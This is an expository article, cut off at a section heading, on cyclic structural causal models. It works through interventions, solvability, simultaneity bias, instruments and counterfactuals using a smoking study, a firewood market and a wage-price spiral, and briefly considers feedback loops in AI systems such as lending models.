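# Equilibrium semantics of cyclic structural causal models and their use for modeling AI systems

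## Causal models, interventions and feedback

A structural causal model (SCM) describes a system with one equation per variable, which gives that variable as a function of its direct causes and outside disturbances. Economists, biologists and computer scientists use SCMs to work out what would happen if someone changed part of a system rather than just observed it. In most SCMs causes run one way, but in a cyclic SCM they form a loop. For example, the price of a good affects the quantity sold, which in turn affects the price, and a predictive model can change the behaviour that supplies its next training data. Cyclic SCMs are usually given an equilibrium semantics, in which the values that satisfy all the equations at once represent the state where the system settles. An intervention changes an equation, and the system then settles in a different state.

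### A model without a loop

Drton (2016), in *Algebraic Problems in Structural Equation Modeling*, starts from a question about smoking in pregnancy. Researchers record babies' birth weights, the number of cigarettes each mother smoked per day in the first trimester, and the local tax rate on tobacco. The tax affects smoking, and smoking may affect birth weight. Something the researchers did not record, such as poverty, may affect both smoking and birth weight. With coefficients invented for illustration, the model could look like this:

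```
T = 3 + e_T              tax, in dollars per pack
S = 12 − 2T + e_S        cigarettes per day
W = 3500 − 10S + e_W     birth weight, in grams
```

The equations determine the endogenous variables T, S and W. The three e's are exogenous, meaning that nothing in the model affects them, and here each averages zero. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program. The model therefore doesn't include the algebraic rearrangement of the last line, S = (3500 − W + e_W)/10, which would wrongly imply that a heavier baby would have made its mother smoke less.

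The model's causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here T → S → W. Poverty is part of both e_S and e_W, which makes them correlated. It is a latent confounder, an unobserved common cause of two observed variables, and the graph shows it as a bidirected (two-headed) edge, S ↔ W.

*Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* (Bongers, Forré and colleagues, 2021) defines a perfect intervention, do(X = x), as replacing the equation for X with X = x and leaving the other equations unchanged. In the smoking model, do(S = 0) changes the second line to S = 0 and leaves the third as it was. This removes the arrow from T to S, and also the bidirected edge, because e_S no longer affects S. Average birth weight rises from 3,440 to 3,500 grams.

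Comparing mothers who smoke different amounts would give a different number. Suppose the variance of S is 25 and the covariance of e_S and e_W is −125. The slope of a regression of weight on smoking is then, by Drton's formula, the coefficient in the equation plus the covariance of the disturbances divided by the variance of smoking: −10 − 125/25 = −15. So among mothers as they are, one more cigarette a day goes with a baby 15 grams lighter, while making a mother smoke one more would cost 10 grams. The other 5 come from poverty. (The tax rate offers a way round this. If it is unrelated to poverty and reaches birth weight only through smoking, the covariance of tax and weight divided by the covariance of tax and smoking gives back −10.)

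Few real policies are as drastic as do(S = 0). A campaign might get every mother to smoke three fewer cigarettes than she otherwise would, while the tax and her circumstances still affect how much she smokes. *Cyclic Counterfactuals under Shift-Scale Interventions* (Saha, Rathore and Garain, 2025) studies such changes, including the shift intervention, which adds a constant to an equation and removes no arrows. Here it would change the second line to S = 9 − 2T + e_S.

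### Solving the equations

We can solve the smoking model by starting with the variable that has no causes inside the model and following the arrows. A mother with e_S = 2 and e_W = −50, living where the tax is 3 dollars, smokes 12 − 6 + 2 = 8 cigarettes a day and has a baby of 3,500 − 80 − 50 = 3,370 grams. We can solve any acyclic model, meaning one whose arrows never lead back to where they started, in this way, so it has exactly one solution for every value of the disturbances. A perfect intervention only removes arrows, so the model stays acyclic and still has exactly one solution.

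A loop has no first variable from which to start solving the equations. Bongers and colleagues give the example x₁ = x₂ and x₂ = x₁, which any number solves as long as both variables take the same value. If the first equation is instead x₁ = x₂ + 1, there is no solution. Many other loops have exactly one solution, but the modeler has to check this, both at the start and after each intervention.

For linear models the check is a piece of matrix algebra. The whole model fits in one line,

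x = Bx + e.

Here x is the list of endogenous variables, each measured from a baseline so that the constants drop out, and e is the list of disturbances. B is a square table of coefficients: row j, column k holds the direct effect of variable k on variable j. For the smoking model B contains −2 (tax on smoking), −10 (smoking on weight) and seven zeros. Moving Bx to the left gives (I − B)x = e, where I is the identity matrix, with ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If I − B has an inverse, the model has exactly one solution,

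x = (I − B)⁻¹e.

The inverse looks opaque, but it has a reading in terms of the graph. When the sum converges,

(I − B)⁻¹ = I + B + B² + B³ + …

and each power of B collects routes of one length, as Drton's account of the formula makes plain. The I is the effect of a disturbance on its own variable, B holds the effects along single arrows, and B² holds the products of coefficients along routes of two arrows. In the smoking model B² contains one number other than zero, (−10) × (−2) = 20, so a dollar more tax adds 20 grams to the average birth weight. No route has three arrows and the sum stops there.

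With a loop there is always a longer route. Take two roommates whose moods affect each other, x = 0.5y + e_x and y = 0.4x + e_y, again with invented numbers. The first roommate gets good news worth one point, so e_x = 1. That lifts the second roommate's mood by 0.4, which comes back to the first as another 0.2. The next trip round the loop adds 0.04, the one after that 0.008. In total the first roommate's mood rises by

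1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + 0.008 + … = 1/(1 − 0.2) = 1.25.

The product of the coefficients around the loop, here 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, is the loop gain.

This sum converges only if the spectral radius of B, the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues, is below one. For a loop of two variables, that means a loop gain between −1 and 1. The inverse exists far more often, since a two-variable loop has one whenever the gain is not exactly 1. Some models therefore have an inverse even though the sum diverges. If the roommates' coefficients are raised to 2 and 1.5, the gain is 3, and successive trips around the loop bring the running total to 1, 4, 13, 40. The formula still gives x = 1/(1 − 3) = −0.5, which satisfies both equations with y = −0.75. Taken literally, this solution means that the good news lowered both roommates' moods. But if they start from a neutral mood and react to each other in turn, their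 moods never reach these values.

*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) distinguishes the condition for a unique solution from the condition for stability. The model has a unique solution if I − B is invertible. For step-by-step adjustment to reach that solution from every starting point, the spectral radius of B must also be below one. Equilibrium values alone do not show whether this stability condition holds.

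### Two graphs of the same feedback

We can draw the roommates' moods without a loop by giving each roommate a separate node for every day, with an arrow from Monday's x to Tuesday's y, another from Monday's y to Tuesday's x, and so on. All the arrows in this unrolled graph point forward in time, so it is acyclic and everything in the smoking example applies to it. The cyclic graph has two nodes with an arrow each way, and its variables are the settled moods, regardless of the day. Spirtes (1995), in *Directed Cyclic Graphical Representations of Feedback Models*, regards the cyclic graph as a compact representation of the unrolled graph, which in principle goes on forever.

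The shorthand depends on assumptions about time. One that is easy to miss, as Ni points out, is that the disturbances stay fixed while the loop settles. Suppose the coefficients are again 0.5 and 0.4, and e_x and e_y are independent with variance one each. If the news comes once and the moods settle before anyone measures them, the two moods have a correlation of about 0.75 across many pairs of roommates. If instead fresh news comes every day and each roommate reacts to the other's mood of the day before, moods measured on the same day have, in the long run, a correlation of zero, even though the coefficients are the same. A researcher who fitted the cyclic model to the second kind of data could easily conclude that the roommates ignore each other.

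Kalinin (2026), in *Beyond Directed Acyclic Graphs*, argues that wherever influence takes time to travel, a cycle among variables at a single instant appears only because the model leaves out time, and that including time unrolls the cycle. That seems right about the roommates and about most things that run in steps. Kalinin accepts cyclic models as descriptions at equilibrium or at a coarser scale, so the objection applies mainly to people who read a cyclic graph as an account of what happens from moment to moment.

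Another of Kalinin's points poses more difficulty for the equilibrium reading itself. A gas at equilibrium obeys PV = nRT, which could be the equation for pressure or the equation for volume. A perfect intervention on pressure replaces the equation for pressure, so the modeler has to decide which equation that is, and PV = nRT alone gives no grounds for the decision.

An advantage of the cyclic graph is that it needs no time steps, starting values or speeds of adjustment. Saha and colleagues consider it appropriate when the interest is in equilibrium behaviour, or when measurements are taken less often than the fastest loop cycles. For example, if a loop settles within a week and the survey is yearly, there is not enough data to estimate the daily effects.

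Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, use a thermostat to show what an equilibrium model simplifies and what it misses. A model of long-run behavior can leave out the controller, because the outside temperature, the setpoint and the room's heat balance determine the valve opening at which the system settles. But if a digital thermostat is over-tuned, its valve alternates from one sample to the next in growing swings, and the room no longer settles. The equilibrium model does not show this change because the settling point is still the same.

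### Origins, and the question for AI systems

Economists studied this problem early. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) traces the modern idea of an intervention to a 1943 paper in which Haavelmo imagined a government that adjusts its spending to hold income at a given level. Haavelmo changed the equation for income and kept the equations for consumption and investment. In *Causal ordering and identifiability* (1953), Herbert Simon derived causal order from a set of equilibrium equations by finding its self-contained subsets. In *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, Wold and Strotz (1960) gave mutually dependent equations a causal meaning by treating them as either an approximation to an underlying causal chain or a description of its equilibrium. According to Pearl, they also turned Haavelmo's adjustment into "wiping out" the manipulated variable's equation,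 the operation that do(X = x) now denotes. In 1995, Spirtes worked out which conditional independences a linear cyclic graph implies. In 2021, Bongers and colleagues developed the general theory, which allows nonlinear equations and hidden common causes as well as cycles, and proved under what conditions the convenient properties of acyclic models carry over.

AI systems also have feedback loops. A lender's model of who will default affects who gets credit and on what terms, and the lender then retrains it on the defaults that follow. People adjust their judgements to an AI adviser that learns from people's judgements. Such loops run in steps, so they can be represented by an unrolled graph and often simulated, and anyone who prefers a cyclic graph should justify the choice. The cyclic graph is true of such a system only if the system settles and the intervention in question changes the intended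 equation and no others. Even a true cyclic graph may not be useful. The settled state helps a lender who wants to know where default rates will end up under a new lending rule, but not one who wants to know how bad the next two quarters will be. The question is therefore when a cyclic graph of settled values is both a true and a useful description of an AI system.

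## Price and quantity in a market: solving a linear loop and intervening on it

Suppose a town has a weekly market for firewood. People buy less when the price is higher, and sellers charge more when they sell more, because the extra wood comes from further away. Let Q be thousands of bundles sold per week and P the price in dollars per bundle. With invented coefficients again, the model is

```
Q = 12 − P + U        demand
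P = 0.5Q + V          supply
```

U covers whatever changes the amount people buy at a given price, such as cold weather. V covers whatever changes the price sellers charge for a given amount, such as the cost of diesel. Both have mean zero.

Putting the supply equation into the demand equation gives Q = 12 − 0.5Q − V + U, or 1.5Q = 12 + U − V, so

```
Q = 8 + (2/3)U − (2/3)V
P = 4 + (1/3)U + (2/3)V
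```

In an average week the town buys 8,000 bundles at 4 dollars. In a cold week with U = 1, people want 1,000 more bundles at any given price, but sales rise by only 667. Sellers respond to the extra 1,000 by charging 50 cents more, which cuts sales by 500. That takes 25 cents off the price again, which brings back 250, and so on:

1 − 0.5 + 0.25 − 0.125 + … = 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3.

The loop gain is (−1) × 0.5 = −0.5. Because the gain is negative, the loop dampens a disturbance, whereas the roommates' loop had a positive gain and amplified the good news.

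### A legal price, a levy and a percentage tax

Now suppose the town council wants less smoke and aims to cut sales to 6,000 bundles. It could fix the price by law at 6 dollars. This is the perfect intervention do(P = 6), which replaces the supply equation and leaves

Q = 12 − 6 + U = 6 + U.

Or it could charge sellers a levy of 3 dollars per bundle, which they add to their price. This is a shift intervention. The supply equation becomes P = 0.5Q + 3 + V, and the same substitution as before gives

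```
Q = 6 + (2/3)U − (2/3)V
P = 6 + (1/3)U + (2/3)V
```

A third option is a 100% sales tax, which doubles the price sellers would otherwise charge, so P = Q + 2V. Saha and colleagues treat all three as cases of one operation, which multiplies the right-hand side of an equation by a number a and then adds a number b. The legal price has a = 0 and b = 6, the levy has a = 1 and b = 3, and the tax has a = 2 and b = 0.

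In an average week each policy leads to 6,000 bundles at 6 dollars. The differences appear when something disturbs the market:

| Policy | Supply equation | Change in Q if U rises by 1 | Change in P if U rises by 1 | Change in Q if V rises by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | P = 0.5Q + V | +2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
| Legal price | P = 6 | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Levy | P = 0.5Q + 3 + V | +2/3 | +1/3 | −2/3 |
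| 100% tax | P = Q + 2V | +1/2 | +1/2 | −1 |

Under the legal price, a cold week adds the full 1,000 bundles because the price can't rise to reduce demand. The levy leaves the loop unchanged, so the market still absorbs a third of the shock. The tax makes the price respond twice as strongly to quantity and changes the loop gain to −1. A council that cares about smoke on cold days therefore has reason to prefer the levy to the legal price, even though the two look the same on average.

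The comparison also separates two meanings of "the effect of price on quantity". The direct effect is the coefficient in the demand equation, −1. The council would see it by raising the legal price by a dollar, because a legal price cuts the path from quantity back to price. The total effect of a shift is the change after the whole loop has responded. One more dollar of levy lowers sales by 2/3, which is the direct effect divided by one minus the loop gain, −1/(1 + 0.5). (Usage varies. Ni calls the slope under a perfect intervention the total effect, and in this market that slope is −1.)

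### A solution the market doesn't reach

When the council introduces the levy, sellers first add 3 dollars to the old price and charge 7 dollars. Buyers cut the quantity they buy to 5, so sellers lower the price to 5.50 dollars. Buyers then increase the quantity to 6.5, and sellers raise the price to 6.25 dollars. Each round halves the distance to the equilibrium, where the price is 6 dollars and the quantity is 6.

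Suppose instead that the nearby forest is nearly exhausted, so the price climbs much faster with quantity: P = 2Q + V. The average-week solution is now P = 8 and Q = 4, and it is still unique. But the loop gain is −2, so each round doubles the distance from the solution. If the town happens to buy 5 one week, sellers charge 10, buyers cut back to 2, sellers drop the price to 4, buyers want 8, sellers charge 16, and the demand equation then gives a quantity of −4, which is meaningless.

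In this market, a legal price of 9 and a levy of 3 both have the solution P = 9, Q = 3. The market reaches this solution at once under the legal price, which removes the loop, but never reaches it under the levy. A modeler who only solves the equations would therefore report the same average result for both policies and be wrong about the levy. *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation* (2025) avoids this problem in a similar supply-and-demand example by assuming that the loop gain is smaller than one in magnitude. According to the paper, economists first developed this feedback model to understand irregular fluctuations in markets that were not at equilibrium.

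The 100% tax is a borderline case. Starting from the old price of 4 and sales of 8, sellers charge 8, buyers take 4, sellers charge 4, buyers take 8, and the cycle repeats. Saha and colleagues prove that interventions of this kind keep the solution unique if each round of the original equations shrinks every difference by at least a fixed proportion and no multiplier is larger than one in size. Their guarantee doesn't cover this tax, which doubles one of the equations. The taxed market still has a unique solution, but it doesn't settle there.

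All this depends on how people adjust. If sellers in the exhausted-forest market moved the price only halfway towards 2Q each week, it would go from 10 to 7, then to 8.50, then to 7.75, and eventually settle at 8.

### Which equation a fixed price replaces

In the original market, the council could also get a price of 6 without a law, by promising to buy, at 6 dollars, every bundle that townspeople don't buy. Sellers would then bring wood until the price they need reached 6, so that 6 = 0.5Q and Q = 12. The price is the same as under the law, but the quantity is twice as large, because the promise replaces the demand equation and leaves the supply equation in force.

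In SCM notation, this second policy is also written do(P = 6), but in a model that solves each equation for the other variable, giving P = 12 − Q + U and Q = 2P − 2V. This model has the same equilibrium as the original every week. *ACE Bounds; SEMs with Equilibrium Conditions* (2014), by Richardson and Robins, describes the underlying difficulty. In the economists' market model, demand and supply are each a function of price, and the price is whatever makes them equal. As with pressure in Kalinin's gas example, no particular equation is the equation for price.

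Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, therefore specifies both the variable that an intervention sets and the equation it replaces. Mooij writes the market as three equations, one for the amount people want to buy, one for the amount sellers want to sell, and one that sets the two equal. If a price of 6 dollars replaces the last equation, the model shows a gap, because buyers want 6,000 bundles and sellers want to sell 12,000. The two-equation model is a reasonable guide to the effect of a minimum price, but a poor one for a maximum price below 4 dollars. With a legal maximum of 2 dollars, it gives Q = 10, or 10,000 bundles, but sellers would offer only 4,000, and a law can't make them bring the rest.

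Some economists doubt that one equation can be deleted while the others stay the same. Richardson and Robins quote LeRoy, who wrote in 2006 that the assumption behind this procedure "is virtually never satisfied in economic models", because an outside variable typically affects several inside ones. This reason doesn't seem strong enough. Diesel costs affect both price and quantity in the firewood market, yet the demand equation still holds when the law sets the price, provided that buyers respond to a legal price of 6 dollars as they would to the same price set by sellers. Buyers who expect the law to lapse in spring might wait instead, and then the demand equation would change too. Whether it holds has to be judged for each policy.

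Guido Imbens, in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality* (2019), found it hard to see how an acyclic graph could capture supply and demand, and started from the supply and demand functions themselves. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables* (2025) offers an acyclic graph with one node for the entire demand function and one for the entire supply function, which together determine price and quantity. This avoids the loop, but the graph has no arrow between price and quantity to represent the direct effect of −1.

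### Why prices and quantities are not enough

So far we have taken the coefficients as known. A researcher who has only weekly prices and quantities can't recover them, however long the records are.

With both variables measured from their averages, the model is Q = aP + U and P = bQ + V. It has five unknowns: the coefficients a and b, the variances of the disturbances U and V, and their covariance. The data give three numbers: the variance of Q, the variance of P, and their covariance. The two averages don't help, because each original equation also has a constant to estimate. If the disturbances are normally distributed, the data contain no other information about the unknowns.

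Suppose U and V are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 0.9. From the solved equations,

```
Var(Q)    = (4/9)(0.9 + 0.9)       =  0.8
Var(P)    = (1/9)(0.9) + (4/9)(0.9) =  0.5
Cov(P, Q) = (2/9)(0.9) − (4/9)(0.9) = −0.2
```

A different town can produce the same three numbers. Its sellers ignore quantity (b = 0), its buyers respond to price with a = −0.4, and its disturbances are uncorrelated, with variances of 0.72 for U and 0.5 for V. But fixing the price at 6 by law would cut average sales to 7.2 in this town and to 6 in the original one. If the disturbances may also be correlated, almost any pair of coefficients fits, including pairs with a positive a, which would mean that a higher price makes people buy more wood.

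Regressing Q on P picks out one of these candidates. The slope of the regression is

Cov(P, Q)/Var(P) = −0.2/0.5 = −0.4,

when the direct effect is −1. To see where the difference comes from, put aP + U in place of Q:

slope = a + Cov(P, U)/Var(P), where Cov(P, U) = [b·Var(U) + Cov(U, V)]/(1 − ab).

With these numbers the covariance of P and U is 0.45/1.5 = 0.3, and the bias is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. In cold weeks people want more wood, and sellers charge more because they sell more. High prices therefore tend to coincide with high demand, which hides part of the effect of price. Economists call this simultaneity bias. A regression of P on Q is even worse, giving a slope of −0.25 when the true coefficient is +0.5.

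In the smoking example, all of the bias came from a latent confounder, poverty. Here the regression is biased even without a confounder, and a confounder can add to the bias. If cold weather also ices the forest roads, it raises both U and V. With a covariance of 0.45 between them, the regression slope shrinks to about −0.14, and a researcher might conclude that price hardly matters.

Balke and Pearl made a related complaint in their 1995 paper *Counterfactuals and Policy Analysis in Structural Models*. They wrote that economists often predicted a policy's effect by looking up what had happened in the past when the variable took the value in question. In the firewood market without icy roads, average sales are 7.2 in weeks when the price happens to be 6, so this method would predict average sales of 7.2 under a law that fixes the price at 6, when the correct figure is 6.

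### A toll as an instrument

Suppose the county charges trucks a toll on the forest road and changes it from time to time for reasons of its own. With Z for the toll in dollars per bundle, the supply equation is P = 0.5Q + Z + V, and the demand equation is the same as before. Taking the covariance of the demand equation with Z gives

Cov(Z, Q) = −Cov(Z, P) + Cov(Z, U).

The toll has nothing to do with how much people want to buy at a given price, so the last term is zero, and

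Cov(Z, Q)/Cov(Z, P) = −1.

An extra dollar of toll raises the price by 2/3 of a dollar and lowers sales by 2/3 of a unit. Both figures include the response of the whole loop, and dividing the change in sales by the change in price cancels it. The result, -1, is the direct effect of price on quantity, which the regression missed. The toll works like a levy that somebody else imposed. Such a variable is called an instrument, as the tobacco tax was in the smoking example.

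The derivation relies almost entirely on the demand equation. It does not use the covariance of U and V, so icy roads do not invalidate it, even if nobody records them, as long as the toll is unrelated to the ice. The supply equation matters only because the toll must affect the price.

The method fails if the toll affects demand other than through the price. For example, if townspeople drive to work on the same road, each extra dollar of toll might leave them with less money and directly lower their purchases by 0.3. A dollar of toll then lowers sales by about 0.87 and raises the price by about 0.57, and the formula gives −1.53. The method also fails if the toll is correlated with U, for instance because the county raises it every winter. *Philip G. Wright, directed acyclic graphs, and instrumental variables*, which goes back to Wright's 1928 work on supply and demand, allows for hidden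 causes that link the variables shifting demand to those shifting supply. In its linear model, the remedy is to control for the observed variables that shift demand, such as the season. Finally, if the toll barely moves the price, the formula divides one small, noisy number by another, and the estimate can take almost any value.

If a low toll made wood cheap last month, people may still have a stack at home and buy less this week. When tolls change slowly, this week's toll is then correlated with this week's U, which is easy to overlook. *Identifying Elasticities in Autocorrelated Time Series* (2024) studies the German electricity market, where demand and supply also determine price and quantity together, and stresses that researchers using instruments need to account for this kind of dependence on the past.

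The toll identifies only the demand coefficient. To identify the supply coefficient, the researcher needs something that shifts demand without affecting supply, such as the number of homes with a wood stove. The same formula then applies with P and Q swapped. Each instrument adds two covariances to the data and one unknown, its own coefficient, so two instruments bring the totals to seven known numbers and seven unknowns. For larger loops, *backShift* (Rothenhäusler, Heinze and colleagues, 2015) shows that researchers can use shifts without knowing where they act or how large they are, if they have data from at least three settings.

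### What would have happened last week

Last week the town bought 9,000 bundles at 5 dollars. A council member might also ask how many it would have bought that week if the legal price of 6 dollars had already been in force.

Balke and Pearl answer such questions with a procedure that they designed to work with loops as well. They use the observations to work out the disturbances, then replace the equation and solve again. Last week's figures give U = 9 − 12 + 5 = 2 and V = 5 − 4.5 = 0.5, so it was a cold week with slightly high costs. With P = 6, the demand equation gives Q = 12 − 6 + 2 = 8. The forecast for an average week under the same law is 6, and the difference comes from last week's cold. For the levy, the two equations are Q = 14 − P and P = 0.5Q + 3.5, which give 7,000 bundles at 7 dollars.

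Bongers and colleagues express the same idea with a twin model, which has two copies of the market with the same U and V and applies the intervention to only one. The answer assumes that last week's cold would have added 2,000 bundles at any price, which data may not be able to check. Their supplement to *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables* shows how serious this problem can be with a medical example. We know an untreated patient's outcome and want to know what it would have been with treatment. The answer depends on how the two outcomes are correlated, which even a randomized trial can't reveal because nobody is both treated and untreated.

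The supplement also contains a counterfactual about a market. Someone fixes the amount supplied at s and sees a price p. What would the price have been with a supply of s′? The answer is

p′ = p + (s′ − s)/β,

where β is the coefficient of price in the demand equation. If the council delivers exactly 8,000 bundles from its own forest and the price settles at 5, then delivering 6,000 would have led to a price of 5 + (6 − 8)/(−1) = 7. The formula needs neither the supply coefficient, because the intervention has replaced that equation, nor the weather, because the observed price already reveals it.

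In this example, Bongers and colleagues use separate variables for demand D and supply S, and write the price equation as P = P + (D − S). P appears on both sides because the equation comes from a price that rises while demand exceeds supply and stops when the two are equal. This was their reply to Richardson and Robins, who had argued that an SCM can't represent the market model. An SCM can represent it if a variable may appear in its own equation. The drawback is that D and S no longer determine the price. If we set both to 7, any price satisfies the equation, and if we set D to 7 and S to 8, no price does.

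## Loops with one solution, none or several

When we fixed demand and supply by hand in the last market model, either every price satisfied the remaining equation or none did. The two-line systems from the start fail in the same ways. The system x₂ = x₁, x₁ = x₂ is compatible with every probability distribution that keeps the two variables equal. The system x₂ = x₁, x₁ = x₂ + 1 has no solution, because each trip round the loop adds one. In both systems the loop gain is exactly 1. Adding random disturbances doesn't help, because x₁ = x₂ + e₁ and x₂ = x₁ + e₂ together require e₁ + e₂ = 0, which has probability zero when the disturbances are continuous and independent.

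A linear loop has one solution, none or infinitely many. A nonlinear loop can also have two or three. Suppose the roommates react strongly to each other's moods, but moods can only get so good or so bad:

```
x = tanh(2y) + e_x
y = tanh(2x) + e_y
```

The function tanh is S-shaped, staying close to its argument near zero and leveling off at −1 and 1. Without news (e_x = e_y = 0) there are three solutions: both moods at 0.96, both at −0.96, and both at 0. The loop gain is the product of the two slopes at the current moods, so it now varies with them. At the neutral solution the gain is 4, so the slightest good or bad news drives the moods away from that solution. At the other two it is about 0.03, and the moods return after a small disturbance.

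Suppose both roommates are cheerful and the first gets bad news worth 0.3. That roommate's mood falls to about 0.64, then returns to 0.96 when the news wears off. If the bad news is worth 0.6, the cheerful solution no longer exists. Both roommates become gloomy and stay gloomy after the news wears off, because −0.96 is also a solution of the original equations. Two pairs of roommates with identical equations and identical disturbances can therefore be in opposite moods. The equations also don't determine what share of pairs is cheerful, since any mixture of the solutions satisfies them.

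### Interventions that remove or restore a solution

A model can have exactly one solution and lose it when someone intervenes. Bongers and colleagues give an abstract example, which we can read as a wage–price spiral with a central bank. P is prices and W is wages, both in percent above trend, and C is the bank's effect on prices:

```
P = W + C + e_P     firms pass on wages
W = P + e_W         wages catch up with prices
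C = −W + e_C        the bank offsets wage growth
```

The bank's reaction cancels the wage term in the first equation, so the only solution is P = e_P + e_C and W = e_P + e_C + e_W. If the intervention do(C = 0) stops the bank from reacting, the first two equations become P = W + e_P and W = P + e_W, which have no solution unless e_P + e_W is zero. If that sum is 1, prices rise by another percent every round. Freezing wages at the same time, do(W = 1), breaks the remaining loop, and the model has a solution again, with P = 1 + e_P.

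Ordinary data from this economy would have shown no sign of the problem, because while the bank reacts, C always ends up at −(e_P + e_W), the only value at which prices and wages are consistent with each other.

### Solvability for a part of the model

The example suggests checking each part of a model separately. Take a set O of endogenous variables and treat everything else as given. Bongers and colleagues call the model solvable with respect to O if there is a measurable function g such that, for almost every value e of the disturbances and for all values x of the endogenous variables,

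x_O = g(outside causes of O) ⟹ x_O = f_O(x, e).

Here f_O stands for the right-hand sides of the equations for O, and the outside causes are the direct causes of O that don't belong to O, including disturbances. The model is uniquely solvable with respect to O if the arrow runs both ways:

x_O = g(outside causes of O) ⟺ x_O = f_O(x, e).

The one-way arrow means that the value g returns solves the equations, and the two-way arrow adds that it is the only solution. An equivalent condition for unique solvability is easier to check: for almost every e, and for all values of the variables outside O, the equations for O have exactly one solution.

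"Almost every" allows exceptions whose total probability is zero, while "for all" allows none. "For all" must include values that the other variables would never take on their own, because an intervention can set a variable to any value. Unique solvability of the whole model doesn't imply unique solvability of its parts, or vice versa. The spiral model is uniquely solvable as a whole but not with respect to {P, W}, since prices and wages have a solution for only one value of C. In the moody roommates model, each mood is unique given the other, but the two equations together have three solutions.

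For a linear model the check is the one from the roommates' first example, applied to a submatrix. The model is uniquely solvable with respect to O exactly when the rows and columns of I − B that belong to O form an invertible matrix. For all three variables of the spiral the determinant is 1. For {P, W} the submatrix is

```
 1  −1
−1   1
```

with determinant 0, so we could have predicted that do(C = 0) would fail without solving anything.

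### Simple models and the contraction condition

An SCM is simple if it is uniquely solvable with respect to every subset of its endogenous variables. A model with 20 such variables has more than a million subsets, but the supplement by Bongers and colleagues shows that it is enough to check those in which every variable can reach every other along arrows within the subset. In the spiral, these are the single variables, {P, W} and {P, W, C}. All acyclic models are simple. The firewood market is also simple, even with the exhausted forest, because its loop gain is −2 rather than 1. A simple model therefore has a unique solution, but the system may never reach it.

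The condition that Saha and colleagues place on the equations, that each round shrinks every difference, secures both. Formally, the equations must form a contraction, meaning that there is a number κ below 1 such that

‖f(x, e) − f(y, e)‖ ≤ κ‖x − y‖

for all x, y and e, where the bars measure distance in one of the standard ways (an ℓᵖ norm). Repeated rounds then bring all starting states to the same point, which is Banach's fixed-point theorem. The theorem applies to every subset too, because holding some variables fixed can't make the others' differences grow. The model is therefore simple. The guarantee for shift–scale interventions with multipliers between −1 and 1 also covers several of them in a row, since the product of such multipliers is again between −1 and 1.

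The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and whether it holds depends on the units. In the original firewood market, a price difference of one dollar leads to a quantity difference of one, so the difference does not shrink and the condition fails. If we measure the price in units of 80 cents, the coefficients become −0.8 and 0.625, and the condition holds with κ = 0.8, although the market is the same. A modeler whose model fails the test should try rescaling the variables before drawing any conclusion.

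*SCOUT* (Turkoglu, Sethuraman and Fekri, 2026) learns cyclic graphs from experimental data with neural networks and rescales the networks' weights during training so that the equations stay a contraction. It does the same for the equations after an intervention, which is necessary because an intervention that changes an equation without cutting its arrows can make a simple model lose its solution. For instance, multiplying the first roommate's equation in the linear example by 5 raises the loop gain from 0.2 to exactly 1. Because of this constraint, the method can't represent the moody roommates or the exhausted forest. Given data from such a system, it would still return a model with one stable solution.

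### What simple models restore

Bongers and colleagues prove that a simple SCM has exactly one distribution for the undisturbed system, one for each perfect intervention and one for each counterfactual. They also prove that a simple SCM stays simple after a perfect intervention or the removal of variables, and that its graph has a causal reading. If setting X to different values changes the distribution of Y, the graph contains a directed path from X to Y. If the distribution changes while all other variables are held fixed, the graph contains the arrow X → Y.

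That may sound too obvious to need a proof, but it can fail in models that aren't simple. In one of their examples, with the second equation written out by cases,

```
x₁ = e
x₂ = 1 if x₁ = x₃, otherwise x₂ + 1
x₃ = x₃
x₄ = x₃
```

the equation x₂ = x₂ + 1 has no solution, so any solution of the model must have x₁ = x₃. It follows that x₄ = x₁, and an intervention on x₁ changes x₄. But the only arrow out of x₁ goes to x₂, and x₂ affects nothing except itself. The second equation works as a constraint on x₃, although formally it is the equation for x₂.

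Even in a simple model, the implication holds in only one direction, because an arrow can exist without a detectable effect. Hidden common causes are even harder to detect. In an acyclic model, if the regression of Y on X differs from the effect of setting X, and Y doesn't cause X, there must be a confounder. In the firewood market, the two slopes were −0.4 and −1 without any confounder, because the loop alone makes them differ. Bongers and colleagues knew of no simple sufficient condition for detecting a confounder between two variables on the same cycle.

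### Leaving out variables that nobody measured

Suppose that in the economy above wages make up only half of a price rise, so W = 0.5P + e_W, and that researchers have data on prices and the bank but not on wages. We can remove W by putting its equation into the other two:

```
P = 0.5P + C + e_P + e_W,   so   P = 2C + 2e_P + 2e_W
C = −0.5P + e_C − e_W
```

This smaller model matches the full one on every question about P and C, including questions about interventions and counterfactuals. The path P → W → C has become an arrow P → C. The coefficient on the existing arrow C → P has doubled because it now includes the wage loop. Since e_W appears in both equations, unmeasured wages have become a latent confounder, P ↔ C.

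We can also derive a graph of the remaining variables from the original graph alone, using an operation called latent projection. We draw an arrow from one remaining variable to another if a directed path connects them through removed variables only. We draw a bidirected edge between two remaining variables if a removed variable or a hidden common cause has directed paths to both through removed variables only. Latent projection can add an extra edge when the effects along two paths cancel, but in a simple model it never misses one.

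The calculation requires that the removed part be uniquely solvable. In the original spiral, where wages catch up fully, we can still remove W, but the price equation becomes P = P + C + e_P + e_W, which has P on both sides, like the price equation in the market model, and no longer determines P. We can't remove P and W together, because the full model has no solution under do(C = 0), whereas any model with C as its only variable has the solution C = 0 under that intervention. Removing the moody roommates fails for a different reason. A neighbour who reacts to their moods can react to the same news in two ways, and one equation can't assign two values to the same input.

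Even when removal works, latent projection can miss an edge. In the four-line example, we can remove x₂ and x₃ together because given x₁ they have the unique solution x₂ = 1, x₃ = x₁. This leaves x₄ = x₁ with an arrow x₁ → x₄, although the original graph has no directed path between the two. In a linear model, latent projection misses no edges if the removed part is uniquely solvable.

### Reading independences from a cyclic graph

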